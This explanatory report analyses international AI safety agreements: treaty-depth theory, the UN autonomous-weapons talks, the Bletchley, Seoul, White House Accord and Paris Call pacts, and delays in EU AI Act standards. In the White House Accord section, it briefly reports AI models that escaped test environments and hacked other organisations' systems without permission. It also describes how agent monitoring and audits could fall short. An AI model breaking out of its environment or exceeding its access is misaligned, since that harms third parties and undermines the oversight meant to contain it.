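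Without such a mechanism, a group can stall even when it needs only loose consensus. The IETF requires only "rough consensus", which means the support of well over half of a group's active participants, as judged by its chair. According to an internal review quoted by Farrell and Simcoe, the IETF had no effective way to handle a single vocal person who was blocking progress.

All this evidence concerns compatibility standards. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, a sponsor wants some standard, even if it isn't its own. A developer that would rather not be bound by any AI safety standard has a further reason to stall, because it gains from every month of delay.

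### Does a wider agreement have to be a shallower one?

Many treaty scholars have assumed that an agreement with more members must require less of each. A 1998 article by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom formalized the argument, and Gilligan's *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) explains it with a simplified version in which eleven countries pollute the same body of water. The countries differ in how much they want to pollute, and they set one limit for all members by majority vote, so the median member's preferred limit wins.

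Suppose the cleanest of eleven countries wants to emit 10 units, the next 20, and so on up to 110. The limit is 60 if all eleven join, but 30 if only the five cleanest do. This trade-off between wide membership and a strict limit is the basis for advising that treaties start with a small group of committed members and let others in as they become more willing.

But the narrow treaty cuts pollution less, despite its stricter limit. Without a treaty, the eleven countries emit 660 units. If countries already below the limit don't pollute more, the wide treaty cuts 150 units and the narrow one only 30, because it leaves out the six dirtiest countries. The case for starting small therefore depends on those countries joining later without loosening the limit.

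Gilligan's more basic objection is that the trade-off exists in this model only because every member has to adopt the same policy. Gilligan replaces the vote with bargaining, in which one country proposes a separate limit for each country it invites. If an invited country refuses, no treaty takes effect and the talks continue. Once a treaty is in place, members punish anyone who cheats by temporarily returning to their old policies. Gilligan proves that here, adding a member never loosens the limit for any existing member other than the proposer, and can tighten it.

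A new member's cuts benefit everyone who has already joined. Those members would have accepted the treaty without this benefit, so the proposer can ask them for bigger cuts without losing their support.

In Gilligan's numerical example, four countries each want to emit 1 unit and a fifth wants to emit 2, for a total of 6 without a treaty. A treaty among the first four limits the proposer to about 0.47 and each of the other three to about 0.33. The fifth still emits 2, so the total is about 3.5. If the fifth country joins, its limit is only reduced to 1.34, but the limits for the three original non-proposers fall to 0.11 each. The proposer's limit rises slightly, to 0.51, and the total falls to about 2.2.

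Gilligan acknowledges a weakness in the proof. The fifth country would be better off outside the four-country treaty than inside the five-country one, and it joins only because in the model the other four can't go ahead without it. Real treaties usually take effect once a certain number of states have ratified them, so a reluctant state can stay out and still enjoy the benefits. Gilligan has shown that wide agreements need not be shallow if every country joins, but not that every country will join, which is the free-riding problem Barrett studied.

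Gilligan's examples fit the idea that the difficulty comes from requiring identical policies. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, allowed its members different levels. When it took effect in 1989, those members accounted for 82 percent of world consumption of the main chemicals. By contrast, countries that share a currency must have the same monetary policy. When European governments planned the euro, they argued over whether a core of committed countries should go first, and they set strict conditions for entry.

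Trade agreements show the same pattern. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60 percent of the world's market economies. Its founders did not exclude protectionist countries for the sake of deeper commitments, and India, one of the most protectionist, was an early member. Each country had its own tariffs. When the European Community adopted a common external tariff instead, some of its members had to raise their duties on frozen chicken, and the United States retaliated.

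Trade is an easier case than AI safety, though. A country can refuse low tariffs to outsiders, so they lose by staying out. Denying outsiders the benefit of fewer AI accidents is much harder. For this reason, Gilligan's formal model does not cover trade, although Gilligan expects the result to apply there too.

How much of this applies to AI safety depends on how the harm arises. In Gilligan's pollution example, harm adds up, so even a modest cut by a reluctant country is worthwhile. Harm from biased hiring software also adds up, so a standard against it can reasonably be less strict for small firms than for large ones. But if a single release is enough to cause a disaster, a lenient limit for the most reluctant developer defeats the standard's purpose. The limit then has to be much the same for everyone, and the trade-off returns.

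Only some aspects of a treaty's depth deter states from joining. Among more than 200 global environmental treaties, those with more specific obligations had fewer members, other things being equal. Clauses on monitoring and enforcement had no such effect. Treaties that offered members assistance attracted substantially more of them, and procedures for settling disputes also tended to increase membership. Similarly, preferential trade agreements with dispute settlement are acceptable to a wider range of countries.

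These are correlations, and negotiators choose which clauses to include. They may include monitoring mainly where the parties already expect to comply, or where it is too mild to bother anyone. The treaties also deal with the environment, where inspectors seldom learn a company's most valuable secrets. Even so, the data weaken the common argument that nobody would sign an AI agreement that included verification. They suggest that negotiators who need more members should first look at what they can offer, such as technical help for countries with few experts.

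### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without meaningful human control, show how a strict consensus rule lets a few powerful members block what the majority wants. Governments have discussed these weapons since about 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. The treaty has 128 member states, and a single objection can block a decision, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

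By December 2021 the discussions had lasted eight years, and most governments at a review conference wanted to begin negotiating new law. They failed to start negotiations, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) attributes this mainly to Russia, the United States, India and Israel. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a ban, but the outcome is not in doubt. The conference instead set aside ten days in 2022 to consider "possible measures". The United States had suggested spending two years on a voluntary code of conduct, but this found little support.

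In 2023 the convention's members told a group of government experts to draw up elements of an agreement. The experts had to work by consensus and could not prejudge what kind of agreement it would be (United Nations, 2025). By August 2026 more than 70 states, 66 of them members of the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

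At the next review conference, in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia were opposed, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and the conference replaced it with "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

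The result is a two-year mandate for the experts to develop an agreement on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, but the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. After 13 years, the parties have agreed to start writing rules but have not yet adopted any.

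The convention's large membership did not cause the deadlock by itself. Suppose the convention had used the ISO/IEC limit on objections, and 100 of its 128 members had supported binding rules. The proposal would have passed even if the other 28 had all voted against it, because they would have made up only 22 percent of the vote. If the convention had instead kept its consensus rule but included only the seven countries behind the proposal and the three best-known opponents, it would still have been deadlocked. Those ten governments might have found it easier to strike a private bargain, but their interests would have been just as far apart.

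The other United Nations forum that dealt with the question in 2026, a General Assembly committee, had even more members. In October, 163 states backed its resolution calling for negotiations. Opponents could not block the resolution because the committee can decide by majority vote. But the voting rule was not the only difference between the two forums. The committee's resolutions are also not binding, which makes them easier to support.

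Human Rights Watch has long argued that the willing states should leave the convention and write their own treaty, as other governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. This would solve the problem of agreement, but the treaty would not include several of the countries that make the weapons. Any small group of willing parties runs the same risk.

### The parties that have to be there

A voting rule can take away a party's veto over a standard's text, but it can't make the party adopt the standard. When adoption is voluntary, success therefore depends on how many parties' adoption is essential, rather than on how many belong to the body that wrote the standard. For example, a standard might be useless unless three particular developers adopt it. If each independently has a 95 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all three do is 86 percent, whether the body has 20 members or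 120. If eight developers are essential, the chance drops to 66 percent.

The figure of 0.95 is probably too high for essential parties. They are essential because they do the most of what the standard restricts, so they usually have the most to lose from it. The opponents in the autonomous weapons talks were major arms producers, and for frontier AI the essential parties are the leading developers and the governments that could regulate them. If each of three essential parties has a 0.6 probability of signing, the chance that all three sign is 22 percent. Adding a hundred more willing members would not raise that chance unless they brought something the three wanted, such as market access.

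A body that wants to speed up its work may therefore gain little by excluding its less important members. They add few vetoes if they vote with a bloc, and none if the body decides by majority. Finding out which parties the standard needs, and what each would lose by signing, would help more. The body can offer those parties different terms if the harm adds up across parties. If a single breach is enough to cause the harm, it needs another way to make signing worthwhile and should expect long negotiations, even among only three parties.

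## What have the AI safety pacts signed so far committed anyone to?

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have made five main multi-party pacts on the safety of advanced AI. None is a treaty, and none imposes legal duties or penalties. Each lacks at least one essential party.

Governments issued the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England in November 2023. Companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Six months later, nine countries and the European Union launched a network of public institutes that test AI models. In September 2026, six American companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and in November a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

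| Pact | Who signed | Essential parties missing | Strongest obligation | Deadlines | Checks and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | All frontier developers | To "support an internationally inclusive network of scientific research" | Another meeting in 2024 | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot | "Not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if its risks stay above the company's own threshold | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Companies report on themselves; no penalties |
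| Network of AI institutes, November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | China; all frontier developers | None; its role is "making evaluation methods and results more comparable" | None | Joint tests of models, but no checks on members; no penalties |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, with President Trump | All developers outside the United States | To work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" | None at signing; later 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Outside audit; no penalties |
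| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six governments, ten companies and four civil-society organisations | The United States and China; Google, Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers | To "implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control" | None | Outside evaluation "where appropriate"; no penalties |

### From naming the danger to promising to stop

The Bletchley Declaration is the only one of the five that both the United States and China signed. Its signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that the companies building them had a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe. But no company signed, and the governments promised to support research, cooperate on policy and meet again. They could do this without changing how anyone builds AI, so the Declaration had very little depth, though it did get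 rival powers to describe the danger in the same words.

At Seoul, each company promised to assess the risks of its models, to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the risks below them. No other promise in the five pacts requires a company to give up a model altogether.

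How much a company gives up depends on where it sets its thresholds, and each company sets its own. One might decide that a model is too dangerous if it gives a novice any substantial help with making a biological weapon. Another might decide this only if a novice could make the weapon from start to finish with the model's help. The same model could then be off limits at the first company and on sale at the second without either breaking its promise.

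This flexibility helps explain why so many companies could sign such a strict-sounding promise. As in Gilligan's model, the parties have different terms, but here each company wrote its own. When a single release could cause the harm, the most lenient threshold matters most.

Sixteen companies signed at first, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) recorded a total of 20 by February 2025. The list is unusually international for a company pledge. It includes Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and three Chinese developers (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI).

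The promise with a deadline was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published such frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the promise required little more of them than they had already done, but it required more of companies that had nothing similar.

The provisions for outside scrutiny are weak. Companies promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal more sensitive commercial information than the public benefit justifies. They also promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their models' risks, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

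About 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement at the February 2025 summit, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories "note" the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits. They did not adopt those commitments or set a date for reviewing them.

### A network for comparing tests

The institutes' network, originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES in official documents). Two leading members have also dropped "safety" from their names. The British body is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

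The network's founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its first joint exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to learn how institutes in different countries could run comparable tests. Later exercises dealt with models' behaviour in different languages and with AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

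This work is mostly a coordination problem, so the network can function without penalties. But a shared method does not oblige any developer to submit a model for testing or to delay a release if the results are bad.

The Paris Call's signatories "recognize the role" that the network can play in making tests comparable and more accessible to countries in different regions, but they gave it no new powers.

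### The four layers of the White House Accord

The Accord is a two-page document subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

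The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. This covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must also ensure that its models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal checking team. Its members find out whether the controls work and make sure that someone fixes any problems.
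3. An outside auditor or evaluator, who independently assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors. It receives reports from everyone involved in the other three layers and ensures that the company deals with the problems they find.

The promise about hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

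The layers are meant to catch one another's failures. Suppose a company uses software to watch its AI agents for hacking attempts. The internal team might plant fake attempts and discover that the software misses half. If the team keeps quiet, the auditor may find the same fault. If managers ignore the auditor, the board committee still gets the report and can order a repair.

The system is weaker when the controls work as designed but the design is poor. Under the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". A company might decide to review only one in every hundred of its agents' sessions, leaving the other 99 unreviewed. If the software reliably does this, it is operating as intended, and an auditor who takes the wording literally could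 approve it.

A common standard could prevent this, but the Accord did not contain one. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord did not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing. The companies agreed only to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. The four layers also do not require a company to publish the auditor's findings or hold back a model that does badly.

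The White House added deadlines on 3 December 2026, announcing that the six companies would form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If both dates hold, the companies will choose their auditors a month before anyone knows what minimum standards the auditors should insist on. Even so, the Accord has near-term dates for specific actions, which the Paris Call lacks.

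Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine, though the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Until then, a company that never hires an auditor faces no fine, though it risks embarrassment and the administration's displeasure.

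### Who signed the Paris Call, and what they promised

Reports differ on who signed the Paris Call, and so do two official copies of it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society organisations. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Canadian broadcaster Global News also counted Japan among the endorsers.

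Japan did not sign. The next day, its chief cabinet secretary told a press conference that the government was still considering its response and that nobody should prejudge a particular approach, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026).

The Dutch list of governments probably records who attended the meeting. Its nine governments are France, which hosted, and the eight whose leaders the French presidency named as participants, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). This casts doubt on the entries for Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom too. The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that the British prime minister joined the call but does not mention signing anything.

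The best-supported count is therefore six governments and ten companies, which BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, also reported. Some reports mention seven companies because seven had executives at the meeting. The companies that signed are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Only some train frontier models. Synthesia, for instance, is known for AI-generated video. The list remains open, so the count may rise.

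The two copies also differ in whether they mention verification, which matters for any safety standard. In the Dutch copy, the participants agree on the urgency of results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification", while the Canadian copy omits verification. If the Dutch copy is an earlier draft, as its list of governments suggests, somebody removed the word before the text was final. But the sentence only describes priorities, so restoring the word would not oblige anyone to allow verification.

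The firmest promises in the Paris Call concern shutdown and disclosure. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down a model under their control, including during training and internal use. This covers unreleased models, which many rules about product releases would miss. But the Paris Call sets no thresholds for when to shut a model down. Developers also commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks.

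The promise on outside testing is much softer. Developers will support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and also "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The reference to existing practices greatly weakens the promise, because a company can argue that it need only continue what it already does.

Elsewhere in the document, the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. How much this requires depends on what each country's standards contain. Companies must obey binding standards anyway, so the promise adds something only where an authority has recognised a standard without making it compulsory.

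Governments committed to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation, and recognised the need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. All the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. But they agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

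Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's announcement gave neither a timetable nor penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that the content was what was needed but would "never work" without regulators to follow it up. The promised repository would at least make it easy to see whether signatories had published anything.

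### The push for a global framework

Some leaders want to go further. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published on the Finnish president's website. It had 22 signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to consider an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

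These demands go well beyond the Paris Call, but strict rules are easier to ask for when most of the companies they would bind are based in other countries. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

Two months later, at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop "within the next year" a global framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight, according to HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*.

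The deadline is only a request. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to press for the framework. Guterres has said he will advise his successor to make it a priority.

The bigger difficulty is the United States, where many leading developers are based. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government would "totally reject" international bodies' attempts to assert centralised control over AI. A year later, Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. The Jakarta Post reported that he also vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry.

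American officials have accepted some contact. The Treasury secretary attended the Paris meeting, according to ABC Color, and American and Chinese officials have discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI. The Accord also shows that the administration will back safety promises that American companies make at home. The administration objects to giving an international body authority over them.

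The UN General Assembly could adopt a framework by majority vote despite this objection, but it could not make the United States apply it. Britain plans to try a smaller forum, the G20 group of major economies, and wants it to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's 2027 presidency, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The G20 includes the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so it could not adopt the compact without American support.

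### Do smaller groups promise more?

The evidence that larger pacts make weaker promises is mixed. The largest and smallest pacts suggest that they do. The 29 signatories of the Bletchley Declaration promised to support research and keep talking, while the six companies in the White House Accord promised to bring in auditors. But the Seoul commitments had more signatories than the Paris Call and contain a stronger promise, and the institutes' network had only ten founding members and imposes no obligations.

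A rough calculation shows that the pattern is weak. Ranked from most to fewest governments and companies, the pacts are Bletchley (29), Seoul (20), Paris (16), the network (10) and the Accord (6). Judging by the wording alone, the Accord and Seoul are the deepest, followed by Paris, Bletchley and the network. A rank correlation measures how well two orderings match. It would be −1 if the smaller of any two pacts were the deeper, and close to 0 if size and depth were unrelated.

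| | Accord ranked deepest | Seoul ranked deepest |
|---|---|---|
| All five pacts | −0.3 | 0 |
| Without the network | −0.8 | −0.4 |

The result depends on whether an outside audit counts as a deeper commitment than a company's promise to withhold a model under thresholds it sets itself. It also depends on whether the network belongs in the comparison, since its members never meant it to bind companies. Even the correlation of −0.8 is poor evidence, because one in six random orderings of four pacts would give a negative correlation at least that strong.

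Comparing more pacts would help isolate the effect of the number of signatories only if the pacts were alike in other respects, and these five are not. Governments wrote the Bletchley Declaration to establish that a problem existed, and they could not promise on a company's behalf to test its models. The companies in the Accord could promise audits because they control their own operations. The two pacts may therefore differ in depth because of who signed them rather than how many did.

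Timing is another possible explanation. The companies signed the Accord nearly three years after Bletchley, when AI was far more capable and several of them had just disclosed that their models had broken into other systems or escaped their test environments. All six are also American and deal with the same administration, which makes it easier for them to agree and harder for any one to stay out. Six companies from six rival countries might have promised much less.

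The wording is also an imperfect guide to depth, because a company that already used outside auditors gave up little by signing the Accord.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed all three of the pacts open to companies. Google, Meta and xAI signed at Seoul and at the White House but not in Paris. The Paris promise on outside evaluation is softer than the one in the Accord, so reluctance to accept outside scrutiny is unlikely to be the only reason they stayed out. They may have objected to oversight by national authorities, or seen little to gain from a pact that their own government had not joined.

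## Can standards be written as fast as AI changes?

Both the White House Accord and the Paris Call rely on technical standards, most of which nobody has written yet. The European Union has been trying to write such standards since May 2023. The first took legal effect in October 2026, and in the meantime the EU postponed the rules that depended on them.

### Forty-one months for one standard

The EU's AI Act sets extensive requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. It states these requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to meet the requirements.

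The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards on 22 May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, datasets, human oversight and cybersecurity. The two organisations accepted and gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had created in 2021. JTC 21 had to start from a draft of the law, because the EU did not publish the final AI Act until July 2024.

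In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC told the European Commission that the work was significantly delayed. The following February, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the officials had found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

After the April deadline passed, the European Commission issued a new request. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) set a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away. This was never realistic, since CEN-CENELEC had said in April that the work would extend into 2026 (Euronews, 2025). JTC 21 itself gave the new deadline as August 2026 in a presentation to national governments, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025).

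That presentation attributed the delay to the novelty of the subject, the time needed to build consensus, and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard. The Commission blamed a shortage of technical expertise. JTC 21 also couldn't adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for AI management systems, to cover quality management. The Commission had ruled it out because the standard's concept of risk and overall purpose differed from those of the AI Act.

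Simcoe found that commercial rivalry contributed to delays at the IETF, but it may explain less of the delay at JTC 21. The Commission cites a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, disagrees and says large technology companies dominate the committee.

### Should a committee give up consensus to save time?

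In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted two exceptional measures, described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They asked the JTC 21 committee to set up a small group of its active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if national bodies supported it in the public enquiry, when anyone in a member country can comment. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

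Several project leaders in JTC 21 asked the boards to restore the consensus process, arguing that handing drafts to chosen experts broke the organisations' own rules and the core principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). Drafters also warned that the faster process was likely to do serious harm, the law firm CMS reported in *Speed vs Safety* (2025).

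CEN-CENELEC replied that the small group's drafts would still go to the full working groups for final comments and then to public enquiry. If a standard skipped the formal vote, JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

This reply works for comments that suggest improvements, but less well for those that expose a serious fault. Until the next version arrives, companies could follow the faulty text and still have a presumption of conformity. As safeguards, national bodies can vote against the draft at the enquiry, which rules out the shortcut, and the Commission can refuse to give the standard legal effect.

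A small drafting group also makes it more important to know who the drafters work for. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

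The first standard to be finished, EN 18286, did not need the shortcut. It describes the quality management system that the AI Act requires of companies providing high-risk AI. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the working group agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, the day the technical boards began their meeting. National bodies then approved it in a formal vote. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and a Commission decision gave it legal effect on 14 October by making it a harmonised standard.

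| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| From the request to agreement in the working group | 22 May 2023 to 14 October 2025 | 29 |
| From agreement to adoption | 14 October 2025 to 12 July 2026 | 9 |
| From adoption to legal effect | 12 July to 14 October 2026 | 3 |

It therefore took a year to turn a draft that the whole working group supported into a standard with legal effect. Skipping the formal vote would have saved only part of that year. The drafting group was the more controversial of the two measures, but it could also save more time because it addressed the longer stage, in which experts were still arguing over the text.

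### The law that waited for its standards

Meanwhile, on 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. Parliament and the EU governments reached a provisional agreement in May 2026. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

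The rules for standalone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products were delayed by a year, to 2 August 2028.

Late standards were one of several reasons the EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also mentions delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for checking conformity. Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* (2026) points to considerable geopolitical pressure on the EU to reduce digital regulation.

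Under the original proposal, when the rules started to apply depended on when standards were ready. The rules for standalone systems would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were ready, and the rules for products twelve months after (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). In that proposal, the dates that eventually became law were only the latest dates on which the rules could start to apply.

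Tying the rules' start date to the completion of standards is fair to companies that want to comply but don't know how. But it also rewards stalling, because a company that dislikes the rules can delay them, up to the latest date allowed, by having its experts prolong the committee's work. Fixed dates remove that incentive, but the rules may then apply before all the standards exist.

Some of the remaining standards could be close to that deadline. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) described their status on 10 July 2026:

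| Subject | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Public enquiry until 30 July |
| Cybersecurity | Public enquiry until 30 July |
| Logging | Public enquiry until 20 August |
| Terms for computer vision tasks | Public enquiry until 16 July |
| Accuracy of computer vision | Enquiry finished; committee working through comments before a new vote |
| Bias | With the Commission; enquiry expected in September |
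| Data quality and governance | With the Commission; enquiry expected in September |

Logging, transparency and human oversight were originally in one draft, but a list from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité shows a separate draft for each. On 21 October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only requested standard with legal effect, and the rest were in development, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

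EN 18286 took nearly nine months from the end of its enquiry to gain legal effect. At the same pace, the standard on risk management would be ready in April 2027. If the enquiries on bias and data began in September 2026 and lasted the usual twelve weeks, those standards would be ready in August or September 2027, only two to four months before the rules apply. These dates could move earlier if the shortcut is used, or later if there are serious objections.

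### A thousand participants and nine months

The AI Act also covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, but for these the EU chose a Code of Practice instead of a harmonised standard. Work on the Code began on 30 September 2024 with a meeting of nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere. Thirteen independent experts, appointed by the Commission as chairs and vice-chairs, wrote the text. They published three drafts for comment and delivered the final version on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline of 2 May but only a little over nine months after the first meeting.

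JTC 21's meeting in November 2025 had about 200 registered participants from 22 countries, according to ETUC. The Code therefore involved about five times as many people, and it took about a quarter as long as EN 18286 took from request to adoption.

The procedures differed in whose agreement they required. A participant in the Code could object to a sentence, but the chairs decided whether to change it. In JTC 21, an expert who disagreed with the outcome could ask the working group to reconsider it. By December 2025, the draft on risk management alone had received more than 400 such requests.

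The comparison is limited because the two projects also differed in other ways. The Code's drafters had a finished law from the start and could borrow from safety frameworks that several developers had already published. JTC 21 had ten subjects to cover. Its harmonised standards also have more legal force, because following them gives companies a presumption of conformity and following the Code does not. Everyone involved therefore has more reason to fight over the wording.

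The Code's drafters also didn't need every company's agreement, because companies could refuse to sign. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025.

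Having appointed chairs do the drafting made agreement faster but did not secure participation. Meta refused to join, but it still has to obey the AI Act, so its refusal did less damage than it would have done to a purely voluntary pact.

### How far AI moves while a committee works

If a capability doubles every T months, then over a lag of L months it grows by a factor of

2^(L/T)

EN 18286 took about 38 months from request to adoption. A quantity that doubles every six months would double a little over six times in that period, growing about 80-fold.

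The real doubling time may be shorter. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. In January 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023 for software tasks. At that rate, if the best model could manage five-minute tasks when the committee started, the best model when it finished 38 months later could manage tasks about 460 times as long, or about 38 hours.

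Shortening the doubling time by less than two months raises the growth from 80-fold to 460-fold. The calculation also extends METR's trend half a year past the date of the estimate. Longer tasks are not proportionally more dangerous, so 460-fold growth does not mean that AI became 460 times riskier. But with either doubling time, a committee that started in 2023 could not have tested its draft on anything like the models of 2026.

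### Thresholds age faster than procedures

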